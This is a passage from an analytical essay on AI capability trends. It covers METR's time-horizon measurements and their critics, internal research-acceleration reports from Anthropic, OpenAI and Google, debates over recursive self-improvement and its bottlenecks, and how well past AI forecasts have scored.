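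Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter, probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model tried a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

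A model's chance of completing a particular two-hour task is therefore usually not close to 50%, and a model that fails once will often fail again on the same task. It matters more to know which two-hour tasks the model can do, and the horizon doesn't show that.

### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same rate.

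AI models can complete longer tasks partly because they recover better from mistakes. In a sample of failures the researchers reviewed, 12 of an early GPT-4 model's 31 came from repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with 2 of o1's 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

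| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
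| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | not given |

The widening intervals show that the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely. The enlarged set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, because timing several engineers on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

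A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January figures, had put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. By November 2026, METR's figures showed no slowdown.

Kwa and colleagues had extended their trend to project that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A working month is about two doublings from a working week. At the recent pace, models would reach it in the spring of 2027, and even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, they would by the end of that year.

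### An S-curve through the same data

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in February 2026 that METR's data did not support exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. Their curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

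Their S-curve fitted the data well, with a root mean squared error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But measuring the error in minutes favours the S-curve. METR had fitted the exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. In minutes, such an error is trivial for GPT-2, which has a two-second horizon, and enormous for GPT-5, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the last few models. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and his co-authors acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

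Later models are a better test of the logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which here is around June 2025. Models released around then had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on METR's original scale, so the ceiling would therefore be near 200 minutes, a little over three hours. In December 2025, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, but the confidence interval was from under two hours to 21 hours, so the true value could still have been below the ceiling.

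In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally because so few tasks are that long. But even the lower bound is above the S-curve's forecast, which failed by a wide margin within weeks of its publication.

Ge and his co-authors also proposed a more interesting model, in which a system's horizon depends on the product of two S-curves:

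horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base curve represents a model's ability after pretraining and other ordinary training, and the reasoning curve represents the gains from training it to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the two curves are multiplied, a new technology can keep the total growing quickly while the old one levels off. The paper proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can keep growing quickly until the last one starts to level off. This matches Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, except that it doesn't assume a new curve will always follow.

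They estimate that the base curve turned in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would turn in June 2026. The model's forecast nearly matches METR's exponential until early July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough. METR's November update shows continued growth. The update is weaker evidence than the result for Opus 4.6, because only a few months had passed and METR had changed the tasks. A defender of the model could also say that a breakthrough occurred, but then the model is of little use for forecasting unless forecasters can predict breakthroughs.

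None of this rules out a ceiling at some higher level. Ge and his co-authors mainly wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. METR avoids fitting S-curves because small changes in early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

### A steadier slope than scale

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from how well the 26 models did on it, then let the relation between difficulty and the time humans need take any smooth shape that never slopes downwards. On all 12 of their measures, the resulting curve predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's kind of curve did.

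The relation is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is only slightly harder for a model than one that takes two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch is a reason to distrust a statement such as "this model has a 15-minute horizon", but much less of a reason to distrust the growth trend, even though models crossed the stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these estimates, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's straight-line assumption had evidently made its horizons follow ability quite closely, even where the conversion into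 minutes was wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth.

Other checks also support the slope of the trend more than its level. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, yet the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope because a set with unusually easy tasks would make every model's horizon too long, which would move the line up without making it steeper. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and likewise treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of human baseline.

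The measured growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, and Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans could also distort the growth rate. Overestimating every task's time by 50% would not change it, but overestimating week-long tasks more than hour-long ones would make recent growth look too fast.

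METR's task lengths also depend on whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues had contractors make some repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A 40-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who already knows the project two to eight hours.

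### Work that no program can score

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. That counts against the idea that progress stalls as soon as work becomes messy. However, a program scored even the messiest of these tasks, and METR later found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result.

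For the November update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. In one task, a model had to design a new way of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers scored the design. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a similar exercise in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release partly with a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

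METR rated the best recent models, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar must be lower than actual usefulness, since METR's staff would not have used any of the designs. There are few such tasks and no natural unit for the results, so nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

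These results fit the explanation in the last section that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. They show that judgement lags, but the improvement over a year makes a complete stall unlikely.

### Delegated research at OpenAI and Google

Companies that build AI have begun to publish figures on how their own staff use it. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results.

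In November, a second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave a better idea of how reliable the intern was. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming jobs for inference (running finished models).

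A success rate of 46% at two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of two to three hours, about a sixteenth of the working week that METR's tasks suggest. Much of this gap may arise because OpenAI counts its own researchers' time, while METR counts the time of people who are new to the project. If outsiders need 5 to 18 times as long, the two measurements could nearly agree. But that range comes from a small set of repairs to one organisation's software, so this is only a plausible explanation.

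The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much more serious. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares 80% horizons, which he estimates at nine minutes for Google's internal work and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI's, according to Faisal. Naam then uses models' scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate what their horizons would be on METR's chart. These are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He finds an even wider gap for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

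One of three objections Naam lists from critics is that Epoch AI's index may not be the ideal measure for the conversion. This matters because he compares real work with a calculated horizon, not a measured one, and the result depends on which model he chooses. When he uses his estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133.

Critics also point out that some delegated tasks may be impossible. An employee might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use a file that it cannot open. Even a small share of such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. For the model in the worked example, the 50% horizon would then fall from two hours to about 80 minutes, and the 80% horizon from 24 minutes to less than five. If more than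 a fifth of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. This could explain why the gap is so much larger at 80% than at 50%.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam replies in part by criticising Anthropic for not releasing data of the same quality, so outsiders can't easily check whether it is.

Naam's case is strongest for people who want to use AI without supervision. An employer who needs a job done right four times out of five cares about the 80% horizon on the employer's own tasks, which include some impossible or badly described requests. Naam's case is weaker as an argument about the trend. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's chart, but the rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% since March suggests faster growth. If success at OpenAI falls with task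 length as it does in the worked example, the horizon became about 3.4 times as long over that period, doubling every four to five months. Neither calculation allows for researchers handing over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, avoids some of these difficulties because its tasks are freelance projects that clients paid for. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the original freelancer, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and half of them took the freelancer more than about 11 hours.

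The best agent in October 2025 succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These scores are well below what METR's chart would suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the slope in the worked example should complete about three-quarters of 11-hour tasks, but GPT-6 Astra completed a fifth of the projects. The kind of work probably explains the gap. Many of the projects depend on visual design, and models are weaker at interpreting images than at programming. A reviewer also looks at everything in the finished work, whereas METR's scoring programs check only what they were written to check. The difference between contractors and insiders cannot explain the gap, because the freelancers were outsiders too.

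The growth is harder for sceptics to explain. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, although no program can decide whether a client would accept an animation. The index was public throughout, so developers may have trained their models for this kind of project, and Anthropic reported the latest scores itself. Even so, a method that improved only work that a program can check should not have produced such a rise. A client who gave all these projects to Fable 5.2 would still have to reject more than half of the results.

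## Whether AI speeds up AI research

AI research differs from work such as freelance animation because a model that does it well helps to build its own successor. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". By late 2026 AI companies had handed enough of their research to models for his argument to matter in practice. Some forecasters now expect AI capabilities to improve faster, while others expect research to be held back by something that AI cannot speed up.

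### When self-improvement accelerates

AI can speed up research without speeding up progress, because researchers find the easiest improvements early and each further gain tends to take more work than the last. The chip industry needed eighteen times as many researchers to keep improving chips at its old pace, even though its engineers were using better and better computers. Progress accelerates only if each gain speeds up research by more than it makes the next one harder.

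Suppose that a company's stock of computers is fixed, that the first doubling in the efficiency of its AI software takes 12 months, and that each doubling makes the next one twice as hard. The outcome then depends on how much each doubling speeds up research:

| Each doubling makes research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times faster | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
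| 2 times faster | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 times faster | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, so some physical limit must eventually end the pattern. AI also improves itself in the bottom row, where research is 3.4 times as fast by the fourth doubling as at the start, but progress has still slowed by more than half. Real companies also hire people and buy computers, which can hide either pattern for years.

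### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing used for training, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

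METR estimates that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

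The public index fits the lower figure better. At 1.4 times the old pace, the best model would be five or six points above Epoch AI's line after a year, which is where Claude Fable 5.2 is. But this comparison leaves out the stronger models that companies have not released.

The rise could be a single jump rather than lasting faster growth, because Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, in the spring of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, suggested that it may have used more training compute than the trend would predict and that later models might return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and no other change, but points out that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026),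 a commenter on the forum LessWrong found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data well.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Acceleration can have causes other than AI speeding up research, such as the reasoning models to which Epoch AI traced an earlier acceleration.

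Readers cannot check METR's 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could help other developers. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer there. But even if METR's opinion that AI caused the acceleration is well informed, it is weaker public evidence than the index scores.

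The exact figure also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The uncertainty is too wide to tell whether the true figure is just below or just above two.

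### What Google DeepMind measured

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the process. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and more investment by the organisation. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

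The following month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more enthusiastic. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next system, so the term does not require AI to work alone.

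The two statements are compatible, though Kavukcuoglu may have changed his mind. The October report was about whether progress had become faster, and Kavukcuoglu was talking about what contributed to progress. In the middle row of the table, AI research gets faster every year and the pace of progress stays the same. A quicker release schedule does not show that progress has become faster, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

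Google DeepMind and METR both relied on the slope of an internal index, so their results are more directly comparable. But Google DeepMind was assessing itself, while METR was an outsider that depended on Anthropic for its data. There may also be a real difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic may be using AI more effectively, or its progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR lists that slow progress among the reasons that the true acceleration could be smaller than its estimate. OpenAI's success rates on delegated tasks are weak evidence of how fast its research as a whole is moving.

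### The arithmetic of partial automation

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster research becomes, because the remaining work soon takes up most of the time. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and that AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes nine days. The other ten days are unchanged, so the project takes 19 days and runs about 5.3 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s,

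overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows how little a faster AI helps once the unchanged part dominates.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The shares refer to working time before automation. Google DeepMind's 88% cannot be used directly in the formula, because a person may spend two minutes or two days steering a code change.

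The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing every kind of work in the same proportions. If writing code takes almost no effort, they might run ten crude tests instead of spending a week planning one good test. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), speaking for himself and not METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the researchers' total output, provided the new code is as good and concise as the old.

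That condition is doubtful. According to a comment on Kwa's note, if coding took half of a researcher's time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding would only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise means either that people have found ways to replace other work with code, or that much of the extra code is worth less. In an example of the second possibility from another comment, a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about his conclusion.

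### Cotra's calculation

Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's progress. Her estimate has three steps, each with its own assumption.

Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose computing and algorithms used to contribute one unit of growth each. If total growth doubles from two units to four while computing still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had originally contributed two-thirds of the growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to two to three times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

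Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for production:

research output = √(labour × experiment computing)

If the supply of computing has not changed, doubling the output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so her range is four to nine.

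Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers must keep speeding up just to hold the new pace. She estimates that after several months, holding it would require about a tenfold gain in productivity, though she stresses that the gain needed could be much more or much less. With a tenfold gain, each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which helps more than having ten times as many researchers because large teams waste effort on coordination. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from their internal models.

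In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had actually made them take 19% longer. The tools are far better now, but the trial is a reason to distrust self-reports of time saved.

The calculation is also very sensitive to its assumptions. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must rise about sixfold if labour and computing matter equally, under fourfold if labour has a weight of 70%, and more than twentyfold if it has a weight of 30%. Starting from METR's 1.4 for all developers instead of a doubling gives only about a threefold increase, before any allowance for new ideas becoming harder to find.

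A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". By Amdahl's law, such a gain is possible only if less than a tenth of the original work still runs at human speed. So either AI already helps people a great deal even with those parts, or researchers have found ways around them, or the true gain is less than tenfold.

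Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. METR's result alone cannot establish that it will compound, because a single doubling of speed followed by a constant pace would have produced much the same data so far.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, though he writes that it "could still go either way". He splits the feedback loop into three links: a better model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, because about two years' worth of progress on the index brought a surprisingly large increase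 in labour. He raises his estimates of the other two only slightly.

### Computing for experiments

Davidson is most cautious about the second link, because researchers have to test their ideas and tests need computing power. A thousand AI systems doing research on the existing supply of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Of the proposed bottlenecks, this one has the clearest mechanism.

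METR's finding counts against the most extreme version, in which more research labour hardly helps unless computing also grows faster. It also counts against the assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model that algorithms improve only in proportion to the growth of computing. But Davidson considers a milder version more plausible, in which computing limits progress to several times today's pace, and a doubling of the pace is too small to test that. METR's reassurance also concerns computing used for training, not for experiments. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing for experiments, some of the acceleration came from that.

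Some discoveries may need experiments that are large as well as numerous. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss algorithms that help only at large scale. Their examples are the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. An automated researcher who tried either idea on a tiny model might see little benefit and drop it. If many future improvements are of this kind, a researcher who runs thousands of small experiments will miss them.

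*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against both worries. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders do not know how close any of them came to slowing progress.

### Data and measures of progress

Computing power is of little use to an automated researcher that has nothing suitable to learn from or cannot tell whether a change has helped. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who argues that improving a score is the easy part of building general AI. She thinks most of the work is turning vague goals into measurements that a model cannot cheat, and making the data and practice tasks that go with them.

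Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as a model's error on text it has never seen. Researchers could also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that methods developed to improve results on one measure often improve results on others. The transformer began as a way to improve machine translation, and reasoning training began with school mathematics and simple programming.

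He also describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared how much public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 contributed to progress in pretraining. Better data contributed more than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, which machine-learning researchers developed without expertise in other fields. An AI that can do machine-learning research might be able to do this work too, so the finding may support Wu less than it first appears to.

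The reply is convincing for pretraining, but less so for work in which experts have to supply examples and judge the answers. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but cannot edit his videos. He argues that AI does not need to learn video editing first, because if it becomes good at AI research, it may find a learning method that makes other skills easy to acquire. That could happen, but it would require an idea nobody has had yet.

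### Research judgement

AI research also requires choosing which ideas to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' ability to do this in August by showing them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

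With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. The August result was barely distinguishable from guessing, and the drop in November may be noise. But 77% is far outside that range, so the gap between models and people is probably real. The newer models were also much stronger at mathematics and programming, so this is one of the few current examples of an ability that stayed flat while others improved.

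It is a narrow example, though. Experts may favour proposals that resemble their own work, and judgement about safety research may differ from judgement about how to train a better model. Models did improve over the year on another test of judgement, METR's exercise in designing evaluations.

An automated laboratory might also make up for poor judgement by testing more ideas. If a person picks a successful idea one time in five and an AI picks one time in twenty, the AI can catch up by running four times as many experiments. The extra experiments may take little computing if each is small, but if each needs a large share of a data centre, running four times as many makes the shortage of computing much worse. How much judgement matters therefore depends on how many important ideas can be tested at small scale.

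### Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagree mainly about the feedback loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from 27 November, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI will set off a "software-only singularity" within three years. He defines this as AI making better and better use of a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data, with gains that compound over many orders of magnitude before they run out. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that the loop would run that far. His median date for full automation is 2040.

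Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research completely. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, but that it may take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and he expects present weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data that models need to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly as a result.

His forecast requires early automation followed by strong acceleration. To put the chance of both above 50%, he must give each a fairly high probability, about 71% if the two are equally likely. METR's report provides good support for the first but, as Davidson argues, only moderate support for the second. Erdil can therefore accept that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace and still consider a runaway unlikely. If the pace rose again over another year without faster growth in computing, his position would be much harder to defend.

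### Adoption outside the laboratory

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that any laboratory breakthrough will change most people's work overnight. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a conference talk from July, compares AI with electricity, which took a long time to transform the economy. On this view, the pace of change after an invention depends on how quickly companies develop useful products and how quickly people and organisations change the way they work. Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously and accepts that it could break this pattern, but he sees no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

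A forecast that AI will be adopted slowly is about the economy, so it does not contradict a forecast that models will improve quickly. It applies least to AI research, because a company can use a new model to help develop the next one before releasing it to customers. Slow adoption could still affect laboratories by limiting their money for computing.

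## How past forecasts of both kinds have scored

AI forecasters have a reputation for expecting too much too soon. It comes largely from a few early remarks, such as Herbert Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion within ten years, and from later failures, such as the dates companies set for driverless cars and then missed. Because a few famous examples are poor evidence about forecasters in general, some researchers have collected predictions systematically, or asked many people the same questions and waited to see what happened.

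### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced many early predictions to their original sources and concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some of the predictions were as optimistic as people remember. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

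Other well-known examples are weaker. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter made many other errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and many services.

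A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what most researchers thought. Of these, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. So even in the most optimistic period, nearly three-quarters thought human-level machines were more than 20 years away.

Researchers then became more cautious. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated specialists at narrow tasks. The forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

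### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the standard reference for the unreliability of AI forecasts. It reports that experts contradicted each other considerably in a database of 95 dated predictions, and that the most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. It also reports that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

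The comparison with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed this and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. People who cite the 2012 paper as proof that experts have no special knowledge about AI are relying on a result its authors have withdrawn.

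The database is also better evidence about people who publish dates than about the whole field. It counts the 1972 survey as one prediction, although the survey covers 67 people, most of them cautious. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts adds that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

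### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019, so his forecasts are unusually easy to grade. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct.

Independent graders were much harsher. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, who used the book as a case study in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged a little over 40% of the 2009 predictions true or mostly true. Part of the gap probably comes from words such as "common" and "routine". A generous grader calls a technology common once people can buy it, while a strict one does so only once most people use it.

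Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with a larger group, who marked more than half of the predictions as plainly false. Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions did considerably worse than his ten-year ones. But scoring by a fixed deadline doesn't distinguish a prediction that comes true slightly late from one that never does. For example, Kurzweil expected people to be using artificial personalities as companions and teachers by 2019, and millions were doing so by 2024.

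### What AI researchers expected

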